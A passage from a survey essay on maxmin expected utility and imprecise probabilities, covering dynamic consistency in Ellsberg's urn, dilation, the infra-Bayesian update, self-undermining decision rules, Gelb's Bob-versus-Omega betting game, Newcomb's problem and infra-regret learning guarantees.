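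If she does look ahead, she knows that she will bet on red after hearing "not yellow", so choosing after the message is worth only 1/3 to her, while choosing without it is worth 2/3. She would therefore give up as much as a third of the prize's utility to stay uninformed. A Bayesian would never do this, because an agent who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility always expects to do at least as well with free evidence as without it. I. J. Good showed this in 1967, as Pettigrew (2023) recounts in *On choosing how to choose*.

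A different updating rule can preserve the agent's preference for "black or yellow" but reverse another preference. In 1993 Gilboa and Schmeidler studied a rule that keeps only the distributions under which the evidence was most probable. "Not yellow" is most probable if the urn has no yellow balls, so the agent now gives black a probability of 2/3 and red 1/3, and she still prefers "black or yellow". But before the draw she also preferred a bet on red to a bet on black, and the new rule reverses that preference.

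Once yellow is ruled out, "red" and "red or yellow" pay the same in every remaining case, and so do "black" and "black or yellow". Yet before the draw she preferred red in one pair and black in the other. Any rule that considers only the evidence and the prizes still available must therefore reverse one of these preferences. To keep both, she has to take account of what yellow would have paid.

### Dilation

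In the urn example, only one of the two messages made the agent prefer the other bet. In other cases, every possible message does. This happens with dilation, where an agent's range of probabilities for an event becomes wider whatever she learns. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman gave the first thorough mathematical treatment of dilation in 1993, according to Chandler.

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. He then tells the agent whether the two results match, where heads matches black and tails matches white. If a fraction q of the balls is black, the probability of a match is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 1/2 for every q. The probability of heads is q given a match and 1 − q given a mismatch. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens her probability for heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range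 from 0 to 1.

She now chooses between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a sure 0.4. Before the report, she values the bet at 0.5 and would take it. After either report, the bet's lowest expected utility is 0, so she would take the sure 0.4. So she would give up as much as 0.1 to stop her friend from speaking.

Philosophers disagree about whether dilation is a fault. Roger White finds it counterintuitive, while James Joyce defends it. Dilation makes some sense as a description of her evidence, because the report ties the coin to a ball she knows nothing about. If the urn contains only black balls, for example, a match means the coin landed heads. Dilation is harder to accept as a guide to betting, because she knows beforehand that she will give up the bet, even though neither report seems to favour tails.

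### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique and the answers to it

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use reversals like these to argue that anyone who defends Ellsberg's choices must also defend irrational behaviour. An agent who doesn't foresee her reversals can pay and get nothing in return, and one who foresees them may pay to avoid information. If she sticks to her original plan, her choice depends on prizes she can no longer win, hence the comparison with sunk costs. They think that people make Ellsberg's choices out of habit, because in ordinary life whoever offers a bet may have rigged the odds, and people carry that suspicion over to an experiment where it doesn't apply.

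Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had already proposed one solution in 2003, which was to restrict the credal set so that updating every distribution in it never causes a reversal. If we combine one distribution's probabilities for the messages the agent expects with other distributions' probabilities for the states after each message, the result must also be in the set.

This restriction is severe for Ellsberg's urn. The probability of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" can be anything from 1/3 to 1. Her set must include every combination of the two. If yellow has probability 2/3 and red has probability 1/3 given "not yellow", then red has a probability of only 1/9, although she knows that a third of the balls are red. The set also contains a distribution on which red is certain, so the lowest expected utility of "black or yellow" is 0, while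 that of "red or yellow" is still 1/3. She therefore prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never reverses her preference. This removes the inconsistency, but it also rules out the preference for "black or yellow", one of the choices that the theory was supposed to explain.

The restriction is easier to accept when each stage has its own uncertainty. The farmer may think the probability of a wet season lies between 0.4 and 0.7 every year, whatever happened in earlier years. If her set includes every way the probability could vary within that range, it already has the required form. But she can't then learn from a run of wet seasons that wet seasons are common.

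In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff kept the original set and changed the updating rule. Their agent forms a plan before she receives any information, and then updates only some of her distributions, chosen so that the plan is still best. If she planned to bet on "black or yellow", she might keep only the urns with at least 30 black balls. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black is between 1/2 and 2/3 and the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1/2, so she keeps her bet. If she had planned to bet on red rather than black, she might keep only the urns with at most 30 black balls, and would stay with red.

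This agent never regrets her plan and never pays to avoid information. But two people who start with the same credal set, hear the same message and face the same bets may choose differently, because one would have won on yellow and the other wouldn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this dependence on prizes that can no longer be won.

Marciano Siniscalchi, who replied to them in 2009 and published a fuller theory in 2011, accepts the reversals. His agent updates every distribution, predicts her later choices correctly, and picks the best plan that she will carry out. He treats her reluctance to learn as a trade-off between information and commitment. If she knows that a message will change her mind, she has a reason to avoid it, as a dieter has a reason not to keep cake in the house. But a dieter usually expects temptation to distort her judgement, whereas the maximin agent expects to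 be better informed and just as rational as before.

Hanany and Klibanoff's answer looks the most promising for someone who wants to defend maximin as a rule of rationality. Their agent gets the result she ranked highest at the beginning, while Siniscalchi's may have to settle for less. The drawback is that their agent must care about what would have happened if the evidence had been different.

### The infra-Bayesian update

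Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, accepts this cost openly. It keeps every distribution but records two things about each. One is the probability that the distribution gave to each state still possible, without rescaling these numbers to add up to 1. The other is the expected utility that the agent would have received, on that distribution, from the states that the evidence has ruled out. Call this amount b(p). After evidence E, an act f has the value

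V_E(f) = the minimum over p in C of [the sum over states s in E of p(s) × u(f(s)), plus b(p)].

In the choice between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", both bets would have paid 1 on yellow, so b(p) is the probability that p gave to yellow. The table shows this calculation for three compositions of the urn after the message "not yellow".

| Black balls in the urn | Value carried over from yellow | Bet on black | Bet on red |
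|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| 60 | 0 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 |
| Lowest over all urns | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

She stays with black, as she had planned. If yellow would have paid nothing, as in the choice between "red" and "black", there is nothing to carry over, and the lowest values are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she stays with red. The same update thus preserves both of Ellsberg's choices.

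The method works for any credal set. The bracketed expression is the expected utility, under p, of the whole plan, which gives her f on the states in E and whatever she would have received elsewhere. She therefore ranks acts after the evidence just as she ranked, before it, the plans that differ only in what she does if E occurs. This leaves her no reason to depart from the best plan or to pay to avoid the evidence.

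The second record is essential. Suppose one distribution gave the evidence a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%. With unscaled probabilities alone, an act worth 10 in every remaining state would count for 5 under the first distribution and 0.1 under the second. The minimum would then come from the second distribution, which she should take less seriously because it predicted the evidence badly. The 0.1 is so low only because it leaves out the other 99% of cases, which b(p) includes.

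The update also removes the effect of dilation. Suppose the agent planned to bet on heads whatever her friend reported, and he reports a match. If a fraction q of the balls is black, the bet contributes q/2 on this branch and (1 − q)/2 on the other, a total of 1/2 for every q. If she takes the sure 0.4 now instead, the total is 0.2 + (1 − q)/2, which falls to 0.2 if all the balls are black, so she keeps her bet.

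The drawback is that outcomes she knows to be impossible still affect her choice. Suppose that yellow would have paid t under either bet, where t is between 0 and 1. After she learns that the ball is not yellow, the lowest value of a bet on black is 2t/3, and the lowest value of a bet on red is 1/3. She bets on black if t is above 1/2 and on red if it is below. If she believed that yellow paid nothing and found out only after the draw that it would have paid the full prize, she would switch from red to black, even though the ball drawn was not yellow.

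Keeping the same records would not change a Bayesian's choices. She has only one distribution, so b(p) is the same amount for every act and drops out of the comparison. When an agent has several distributions, b(p) differs between them and can change which one is the worst case. The agent's state after learning also contains amounts of utility, so it doesn't describe only her beliefs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint that such sets are not beliefs in the usual sense therefore still applies, and a defender has to reply that the records are for guiding action.

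Whether this drawback is too serious depends on when one judges the agent. If she bets on black after the draw for the sake of a hedge she no longer has, she seems to be ignoring what she knows. But before the draw she would have wanted to make that bet, because any other choice would have lowered the guaranteed value of her plan. Someone who gives more weight to her view before the draw is defending maximin as a rule for choosing plans rather than single acts.

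### Choosing how to choose

Pettigrew thinks that arguments from sequences of choices prove less than their proponents suppose. Each shows that a rule does badly in one situation, but the rule may do well enough in others to make up for it. Weighing the failures against the successes requires a decision rule, and using a rival to the rule being judged would beg the question. He therefore asks whether an agent who used a rule to choose among decision rules would select that same rule.

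In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) define a picking strategy as a list of which option to pick in each decision an agent might face. The agent might write one as instructions for a stockbroker. A rule is self-undermining if an agent who uses it to choose a strategy has to reject every strategy that follows the rule.

Their example for maxmin expected utility uses Ellsberg's urn with slightly different prizes, in pounds, which they treat as utility. The agent will face one of two decisions, each with probability 1/2.

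| Decision | Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| First | Black, plus £1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Red or yellow, plus £1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Under maximin she picks "red" in the first decision and "black or yellow" in the second. Whatever the colour of the ball, these two picks are worth an average of £5 as a strategy, and the opposite picks are worth £6. So if she applies maximin before she knows which decision she will face, she will instruct the stockbroker to do the opposite of what she would do herself in both cases.

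The example is close to Raiffa's coin toss between packages of bets, with a pound added to each bet in one package. It differs from Elga's case because the agent will face only one of the decisions, so she cannot combine them by looking ahead. Pettigrew and colleagues show that any violation of independence produces an example of this kind, so every maximin agent whose set contains more than one distribution is vulnerable to one.

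They support the charge by arguing that if a self-undermining rule were correct, it would be correct to reject choices made in accordance with it. Yet it can't be irrational to choose as the correct rule requires. Ulysses had good reason to have himself tied to the mast, but only because he expected the Sirens to distort his judgement. The maximin agent expects no such distortion. She could say that maximin is only for ordinary decisions, not for choosing strategies, but decision theorists present their rules as general, and for every choice between strategies there is an ordinary choice with the same probabilities and payoffs.

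A defender can object that the example depends on well-chosen odds. If the probability of the first decision is below 0.35 or above 0.65, maximin selects its own strategy. *Choosing How to Choose* answers with a more general result. It assumes that the agent has precise probabilities for the decisions she might face, that these are independent of the state of the world, and that ties in expected utility have probability zero. Under these conditions, every strategy that maximin permits is almost certain to maximise expected utility for a single distribution in her set. The proof uses a version of Wald's complete class theorem.

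The farmer's probability for a wet season is between 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose she will be offered a bet that pays 1 in a wet season, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under maximin she buys if the price is below 0.4. This is also the best strategy by maximin's own standard before she knows the price. Whichever prices she buys at, her worst case is a probability of 0.4, and buying below 0.4 maximises her expected utility at that probability.

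Now suppose the bet is equally likely to be on a wet season or a dry one, and the farmer puts the probability of a dry season between 0.3 and 0.6. Under maximin she buys a bet on a wet season at any price below 0.4 and a bet on a dry season at any price below 0.3. If the probability of a wet season is p, this strategy has an expected gain of 0.0875 + 0.05p, which is at most 0.1225 within her range. If she buys either bet at any price below 0.5, her expected gain is 0.125 for every p. A Bayesian who gives a wet season a probability of one half would use this second strategy, which has a higher expected gain than the maximin strategy under every distribution in the farmer's set.

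Pettigrew had found something similar by calculation in his 2023 draft. He considered decisions with two options and two states, where each utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For several ranges of probabilities, including 0.1 to 0.3, an agent who uses maximin to choose a rule prefers to maximise expected utility at the midpoint of her range. Maximin over outcomes does select itself, but Pettigrew doesn't consider this much of an achievement, since it happens only because every rule has the same worst case, a decision in which all the options are worth 0.

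These results apply to maximin more directly than the paper's abstract suggests. Pettigrew and colleagues say there that popular rules for imprecise probabilities "never straightforwardly undermine themselves". That is true of E-admissibility and maximality, since each permits some of the strategies that follow it, namely those that maximise expected utility for the same distribution in every decision. But their urn example shows that the claim is false for maxmin expected utility.

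A maximin agent can still escape this objection if she knows as little about her future decisions as she does about the urn. If the probability of facing the first decision could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest expected value is 3.33 for her own strategy and 1 for the opposite strategy. More generally, if she takes the worst case over all the decisions she might face, she can't do better than to maximise the lowest expected utility in each one. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that it is troubling enough if she would have to give up her strategy as soon as she learned how often the decisions occur.

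She can also stick to the better strategy once she knows which decision she faces. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek discuss a similar response for theories of risk, in which the agent changes her probabilities when she learns which decision she faces, even though this tells her nothing about the state. They consider this a significant drawback. The infra-Bayesian update lets a maximin agent stick to the better strategy because it carries over what she would have received in the other decision. A farmer who updates this way would buy either bet at any price below 0.5. She would choose exactly as a Bayesian with a probability of one half does, but she would use 0.4 if she expected only bets on a wet season.

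## Bob, Omega and bets against a better predictor, 2014 to 2026

An opponent, unlike an urn or a season, might react to the person betting. Since 2014, researchers in AI theory have used imaginary opponents to argue both for and against maximin. Nate Soares, who devised the Game of Drawers, thought that a maximin agent behaves as though she had such an opponent even when she has none. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the founders of infra-Bayesianism, replied in effect that some agents do have one, and that a Bayesian is helpless against it.

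### A coin of unknown weighting

Soares's example is a coin that comes up heads either 40% or 60% of the time. For $0.50, a player can buy a ticket that pays $1.10 if the coin lands heads, or one that pays the same if it lands tails. Her average profits, in dollars, are these:

| Purchase | Heads has probability 0.4 | Heads has probability 0.6 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | −0.06 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
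| Tails ticket | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Both tickets | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Bayesian who considers the two weightings equally likely values either ticket at $0.05 and buys one. Under maxmin expected utility, the player refuses each ticket on its own but buys the pair.

Soares asked what a Bayesian would have to be like to refuse the single tickets. One such Bayesian, Paranoid Perry, believes that nature chooses the weighting after Perry has chosen a ticket, and always chooses the worse one. Perry has to believe this even if the coin has already landed. Another, Cautious Caul, thinks that each weighting exists in a different part of reality and cares only about the part where the odds are worse. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares argues that maximin is a bad rule for the same reason that Perry and Caul are strange.

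A maximin player can answer that she has neither Perry's beliefs nor Caul's values, and only wants to avoid depending on a number she doesn't know. But she can do that without refusing. As in the tennis bet, she can flip a fair coin of her own to choose a ticket, for an average profit of $0.05 whatever the weighting is. By her own rule, she should therefore buy a ticket at random. She has reason to refuse only if she can't randomise or suspects the seller.

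Soares agreed that turning down bets offered by other people is a decent rule of thumb. He objected to an agent who acts on the same suspicion when nobody is on the other side of the bet.

### Two questions and a predictor

In an argument from the time when she called her theory quasi-Bayesianism, Kosoy imagines a Bayesian betting against Omega, which knows more than the Bayesian does and can predict her. A Bayesian never needs to randomise, because by her own probabilities some fixed choice is always at least as good as any mixture. She also never has to turn down a bet if she may pick her side, since at least one side has an expected value of zero or more. Omega offers her only bets on which she will pick the wrong side, so she loses every time. The Bayesian may suspect this, but Kosoy holds that she cannot justify refusing while she remains a Bayesian.

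Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) turns this into a game with numbers. The answers to two questions, A and B, are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega chooses which question to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet gains $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian, so he has a joint probability distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question. Gelb has him assume that his bet doesn't influence the true answer. The argument also needs him to assume that it doesn't influence which question Omega asks. Whatever he hears, he then bets on the answer he finds more likely. If m is his probability of being right, m is at least 1/2, and he values the bet at

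1.1 × m − 1 × (1 − m) = 2.1m − 1,

which is at least $0.05. No distribution that respects his assumptions could lead him to refuse. He would even pay a fee of up to $0.05 a round to take part, which amounts to betting that Omega cannot pick out his mistakes.

Omega can, however. Suppose Bob would answer yes to both questions:

| True answers to A and B | Question that Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
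| Yes, yes | Either | Gains $1.10 |
| Yes, no | B | Loses $1 |
| No, yes | A | Loses $1 |
| No, no | Either | Loses $1 |

The four rows are equally likely, so Bob's average result is (1.10 − 3)/4, a loss of $0.475 a round. At the highest fee he would accept, he loses an average of $0.525. Any other fixed pair of answers does just as badly, because Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time and loses to Omega otherwise.

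Over 100 rounds, Bob can expect to win about 25. He needs 48 wins to break even, and his chance of getting that many is less than one in a million. If Omega could choose from ten questions in each round, it would fail to find a mistake only once in 1,024 rounds. That is close to Kosoy's version, in which the Bayesian always loses.

Gelb calls the game a Dutch book, the traditional name for a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The traditional bookmaker knows nothing that the victim doesn't, and profits only because the victim's probabilities are inconsistent. Bob loses because Omega knows the answers, and he can still win any particular round. His probabilities are consistent, and losing to somebody better informed doesn't show otherwise. But Bob's willingness to keep playing after losing three rounds out of four for years does seem to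 be a fault.

### Why Ingrid refuses

Gelb's other player, Ingrid, uses maxmin expected utility. She agrees with Bob that the four pairs of answers are equally likely and that her bet doesn't change them. But she has no settled view of how Omega picks its question, so her credal set contains every distribution in which the question depends on the answers.

One of these distributions is the table above, under which betting yes on both questions is worth −$0.475. Each of the other fixed pairs of answers does equally badly under some distribution. If she bets on A and refuses B, her worst case is −$0.50, because she would get A wrong half the time and Omega might ask A exactly then. Refusing is worth 0 under every distribution, so she refuses. She would also refuse after hearing the question, because her probability for yes then dilates from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

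To refuse the bets, Ingrid has to take the minimum over her distributions. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy pointed out that an agent who averages over her set of distributions ends up back in the Bayesian setting. The average of Ingrid's distributions is itself in the set, and Bob's calculation shows that under each distribution in the set, some bet is worth at least $0.05. Refusing is therefore not the best option under any of them, so E-admissibility forbids it, as expected utility does.

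### A private coin

Gelb's claim that betting always has a negative value for Ingrid holds only for fixed answers. If she has a coin that Omega can't predict, she can bet yes on heads and no on tails. She is then right half the time, whichever question Omega asks and whatever the answer is, so she earns $0.05 on average in every state. Refusing earns nothing in every state, so it is inadmissible, and Ingrid should play even under maxmin expected utility.

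Kosoy anticipated this reply to her argument. She granted that Bob could win by randomising, but said he would need a reason to do so, and that maximin supplies one. Under the least favourable prior, the question Bob hears carries no information about its answer, so yes, no and the coin toss are each worth $0.05 to him. He may toss the coin, but expected utility theory gives him no reason to prefer it to an answer that Omega can predict. If he leans even slightly towards yes, at 51%, yes is worth $0.071 to him and the toss still $0.05, so he gives an answer that Omega can predict. So although the coin toss is best for some prior, as the complete class theorem requires, a Bayesian with that prior need not choose it.

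This seems to be a real advantage of maximin, though not the one Gelb describes. The rule gives Ingrid a reason to be unpredictable, while a Bayesian is at best indifferent. But once the coin has landed, she would want to withdraw, as in the tennis bet, unless she uses the infra-Bayesian update.

The coin is no use if Omega can predict it too. Suppose Omega foresees a fraction k of her tosses. Her average result is then

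0.05 × (1 − k) − 0.475 × k = 0.05 − 0.525k,

which is negative once k is above 2/21, or about 9.5%. An Ingrid who can't rule out a better predictor than that refuses after all.

Wald's theorem in its original form no longer applies to her decision. It compares options state by state, assuming that the state would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. But if Omega asks B because it foresees that she will get B wrong, then "Omega asks B" is not a state in Wald's sense, since a different toss would have led Omega to ask a different question. The assumption holds again if the states are methods that Omega might use, such as "asks whichever question the player will get wrong". Refusing is the best option in that state, so it is admissible again. Any Bayesian who gives that state enough probability can then also refuse, which leads to the replies on Bob's behalf.

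### What an offer reveals

Readers of Kosoy's argument objected that a Bayesian may know that others are better informed, and may take the offer of a bet as evidence that the other side expects to win. Economists had developed this idea long before. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, argued that people who refuse both sides of a bet may be maximising expected utility against someone who could know more than they do.

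In his main example, two people consider a bet at even odds on whether a Republican will win an election. The optimist starts with a probability of 3/4 and the pessimist with 1/4. Each then sees a private signal, a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher if a Republican will win. If the optimist ignored what the pessimist might know, he would bet on a Republican whenever his signal was above 1/4. But the bet goes ahead only if both accept, and in equilibrium the pessimist accepts only with a signal of at most 1/2.

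Suppose the optimist's signal is 0.4. On his own information, a Republican victory has a probability of 2/3, and the bet looks good. But the pessimist is willing to bet only with a signal of at most 1/2, which is three times as likely if the Republican loses. Given that willingness, the probability of a Republican victory drops to 0.4, so the optimist should decline. In equilibrium he accepts only with a signal of at least 1/2. If the optimist's initial odds are no more than four times the pessimist's, they never bet.

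Morris shows that if signals vary smoothly enough, each person has a range of odds at which he will bet on neither side, much like a maximin agent. This requires only some probability that the other person knows more. Morris grants that one can imagine people refusing to bet even when no opponent is informed, but he doubts that such cases matter much for economics.

Bob's position is slightly different because he can choose his side. If hearing question A just told him that the correct answer was probably no, he would bet on no. He has a reason to refuse only if he thinks Omega's choice of question depends on the answer he is going to give. In that case, hearing A lowers his probability for yes to 1/4 if he intends to say yes to both questions, and raises it to 3/4 if he intends to say no to both. Either way, he has a reason to switch, and refusing is his only stable choice unless he can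 randomize with a private coin.

Gelb considers this an odd causal structure for Bob to believe in. It would be odd if Bob's answer changed facts that were already settled. But if Bob settles on a plan before the round starts and Omega works it out, the plan affects the question in an ordinary way and leaves the true answers unchanged. Bob has to give up the assumption about the question, which is false in this game.

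### How Bob could learn to refuse

Suppose Bob gives a probability of 1% to Omega being skilled, in which case he will win only a quarter of his bets, and 99% to Omega choosing its questions blindly, in which case he will win half. Ingrid's calculation for her coin also applies to Bob. If he thinks only about the next round, he refuses to bet once his probability that Omega is skilled exceeds 9.5%.

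Each loss multiplies Bob's odds that Omega is skilled by 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1.5, and each win halves them. Six losses in a row would make him stop. With the usual mix of wins and losses against a skilled Omega, he stops after about 18 rounds, having lost between eight and nine dollars.

A more careful Omega could keep Bob playing. With enough questions to decide almost every result, it could let him win three rounds in every eight. Five losses multiply the odds that Omega is skilled by about 7.6, and three wins divide them by 8, so the odds fall by 5% with each set of eight. Starting from 1%, they never get high enough within a set to make him stop. Bob keeps betting and loses $1.70 every eight rounds, while growing steadily more certain that Omega is choosing blindly. Neither of his hypotheses is true, but that one fits the results better.

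He can fix this with a broader prior. Suppose he treats his rate of winning as an unknown constant and considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After w wins in n bets, his probability of winning the next one is (w + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. He bets if this is above 10/21, the rate at which he breaks even. With a little algebra, that condition is the same as

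2.1w − n > −0.1,

and the left-hand side is exactly his total winnings so far. He therefore never bets when he is down by $0.10 or more. Since a bet can cost him only $1, his losses in the whole game stay below $1.10, however clever Omega is and however long the game lasts.

So a Bayesian can do quite well in Gelb's game without a credal set, a coin or any model of how Omega thinks. He only has to drop the assumption that his bets have no effect on the questions and learn from his results. An ordinary reinforcement learning program would do the same, since it learns which actions bring rewards without needing an explanation of why they do.

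### Whether Bayesians are dogmatic

Kosoy answers that Bob has been lucky in his opponent. She told AXRP (2021) that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." Bayesians have to calculate with their hypotheses, so they can only use ones simple enough to handle. They give every other hypothesis probability zero, which no evidence can raise.

Predictors make the problem unavoidable. Gelb explains that an agent cannot have a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. If Omega contains a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't contain a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob himself.

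Gelb shows what can go wrong when a prior leaves out the truth, using the example of a forecaster who applies Laplace's rule to a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, she gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't come up at all in the next run. Her forecasts never converge, although the pattern is simple, because her prior includes only coins with a constant bias.

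Yet the same forecaster would make money at Bob's odds by always betting on the side that had come up more often so far. She would lose roughly the first third of each long run and win the rest, for a profit of about $0.40 a bet. Wrong hypotheses lead to ruin only if an opponent also adapts to the forecaster's mistakes.

Omega can adapt to the improved Bob, for instance by varying the stakes. It might let him win nine rounds at the usual stakes, then offer a bet at a thousand times those stakes on a question it knows he will get wrong. Bob wins 90% of his bets, so he estimates his chance of winning at 90% and accepts, losing about $990 in every ten rounds. He could estimate a separate rate for each size of bet, but Omega could then let him win the large bets on some subjects and lose them on others, or change its method every time his estimates caught up. For each such trick, some Bayesian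 prior would let Bob learn to resist it. Kosoy claims that no agent with limited computing power has a prior that covers them all.

That seems right, and it is a better argument than the original game. Ingrid's hypothesis about Omega is easy to state because it leaves open how Omega chooses, so she is safe from Omega's tricks without having to list them. But if Omega is in fact choosing blindly, she gives up $0.05 a round by refusing, and if it is incompetent in some way that favours her, she gives up more. To collect those gains she needs narrower hypotheses as well, and she can't include every one of those either. One sceptic of infra-Bayesianism suspects that its hypotheses, too, would have to be impossibly detailed for an agent to do well with them.

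A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether complexity is the obstacle, since a learner can identify a hypothesis that she could never simulate. In the reader's example, a machine takes any network of points and lines and returns a number. The learner doesn't know whether the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another or the size of the largest group with no connections among them. Neither is feasible to calculate in general for a large network. But she can find out which one the machine returns by giving it a network of n points in which every point is connected to every other. The answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second.

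The reply to this comment is that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, because a set of hypotheses that we could write down and a program could learn from is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the real universe. That may well be true, but the improved Bob needed only a rough hypothesis about how often he wins. It is an open question how many opponents an agent can handle with rough hypotheses of that kind.

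### Newcomb's problem

Predictors like Omega come from an older puzzle. In the version given in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega sets down two boxes and leaves. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions.

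The puzzle is a useful check on whether maximin is what protects Ingrid from predictors. If she treats the prediction as a state that her choice can't affect, her options are these:

| Choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows maximin takes both boxes, and against a reliable Omega she ends up with $1,000. Considering the worst case doesn't help her, because her list of states is wrong.

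Kosoy solves this by changing the hypothesis. An imaginary opponent guesses what the agent will do, and if the guess is wrong, the agent receives an enormous reward. One commenter compared this to a rich sponsor who will pay a billion dollars to anyone who proves Omega wrong. The billion replaces the two entries in the table where the prediction is wrong. The lowest payoff is now $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so Ingrid takes one box and gets the million.

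Critics reply that the answer depends entirely on the sponsor. No one ever collects the billion, so the calculation gives the same answer as assigning probability zero to a mistaken prediction, which a Bayesian can do without taking any minimum. Kosoy accepts that the reward is not part of the original problem but defends it by its results. She argues that if Omega sets out the boxes repeatedly, an agent with this hypothesis learns to collect the million each time, and an observer would have to call that behaviour rational whatever the agent believes about imaginary rewards. The method also differs from the simple Bayesian calculation in some related problems, where an agent does best by accepting a loss that would benefit her only in cases she already knows haven't happened.

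A Bayesian can reach the same choice in Newcomb's problem by different reasoning. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) assumes that Omega is a Bayesian with all of the player's data and possibly more. The player's only optimal choice is to take both boxes if she doesn't believe that Omega knows more than she does about how she decides, and to take one box if she expects Omega to know nearly everything about it. Like Bob's, her choice depends on what she believes about the predictor. In both puzzles, an agent who models the predictor's behaviour as independent of her own does badly, whether she takes the average over her distributions or the minimum.

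### Other rules that refuse

Even where a Bayesian does badly, maximin isn't the only alternative. Bewley's inertia rule, under which an agent leaves the status quo only for something better under every distribution, also leads her to refuse Omega's bets if she can't randomise. So does minimax regret, if we treat each of Ingrid's distributions as a state and compare every plan with the best one under that distribution.

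Under the distribution in Gelb's table, the best plan is to answer no to both questions. It wins three quarters of the time and is worth 2.1 × 0.75 − 1 = $0.575, the most any plan can earn under any of the distributions. The largest regret from refusing is therefore $0.575. Answering yes to both loses $0.475 under the same distribution, so its regret there is $1.05.

| Plan | Lowest expected value | Largest regret |
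|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers to both questions | −$0.475 | $1.05 |
| A fixed answer to one question, refusing the other | −$0.50 | $1.075 |
| Refusing both | $0 | $0.575 |
| Answers chosen by a private coin | $0.05 | $0.525 |

In both columns, refusing comes out best if Ingrid has no coin, and tossing the coin comes out best if she has one. Inertia also favours the toss when she has a coin, because tossing is better than refusing under every distribution.

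Maximin, inertia and minimax regret still agree when the prize changes. Without a coin, all three have Ingrid refuse until a correct answer pays more than $3, and then give fixed answers, which would make a profit even if Omega caught every mistake. The rules agree in this game because refusing has the same value under all her distributions and the four pairs of fixed answers mirror one another. Anyone persuaded by Ingrid's refusal has a reason to want a rule that allows refusing both sides of a bet. A reason to prefer maximin to the other two rules has to come from choices where they disagree, such as the farmer's insurance contract or the third crop that reverses the farmer's preference between the other two.

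## Performance guarantees and learnability as grounds for maximin, 2020 to 2026

Omega's bets gave maximin no advantage over inertia or minimax regret. Kosoy's main defence of maximin doesn't depend on an opponent. She argues that an agent should value a policy by its worst case under a hypothesis because that is the most the agent can count on if the hypothesis is true. If the agent can also learn which of its hypotheses to rely on, then in the long run it does at least as well as the best of the true ones guarantees, even if none of them describes the world completely.

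### What a partial hypothesis guarantees

A partial hypothesis, which infra-Bayesians call a law, restricts what may happen and leaves the rest open. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, treat it as a function M that assigns to each action a credal set over what the agent may observe next. On every round, Nature may pick any distribution in that set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. An action's guaranteed reward is its lowest expected reward over the set, and the value v(M) is the highest guaranteed reward of any action. The agent's regret against M over T rounds is

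T × v(M) − her expected total reward,

in whichever environment allowed by M makes this difference largest. This quantity is her infra-regret. Ordinary regret compares her with the best policy for the true environment, whereas infra-regret compares her with a guarantee. She learns a set of hypotheses if her average regret per round against each of them falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.

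Suppose a machine prints a long sequence of zeros and ones. Before each bit, an agent may pass or bet on its value, gaining 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. She has four hypotheses: every even-numbered bit is 1, every even-numbered bit is 0, every odd-numbered bit is 1, and every odd-numbered bit is 0. If the first is true, she can guarantee 1 on each even round and 0 on each odd round, for a total of 500 over 1,000 rounds.

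She can learn this set with a simple strategy. She treats even and odd bits separately and passes on the first bit of each kind. She then bets that each bit will match the earlier ones of its kind, until two disagree. At that point both hypotheses about that kind of bit are false, and she passes on it from then on. If the even bits are all 1, she wins 499 even rounds and loses at most 1 on the odd rounds, whatever the odd bits are. Her total is at least 498, so her regret is at most 2, and this bound holds for a sequence of any length. If the odd bits are constant too, she earns 998, although no single hypothesis guaranteed more than 500.

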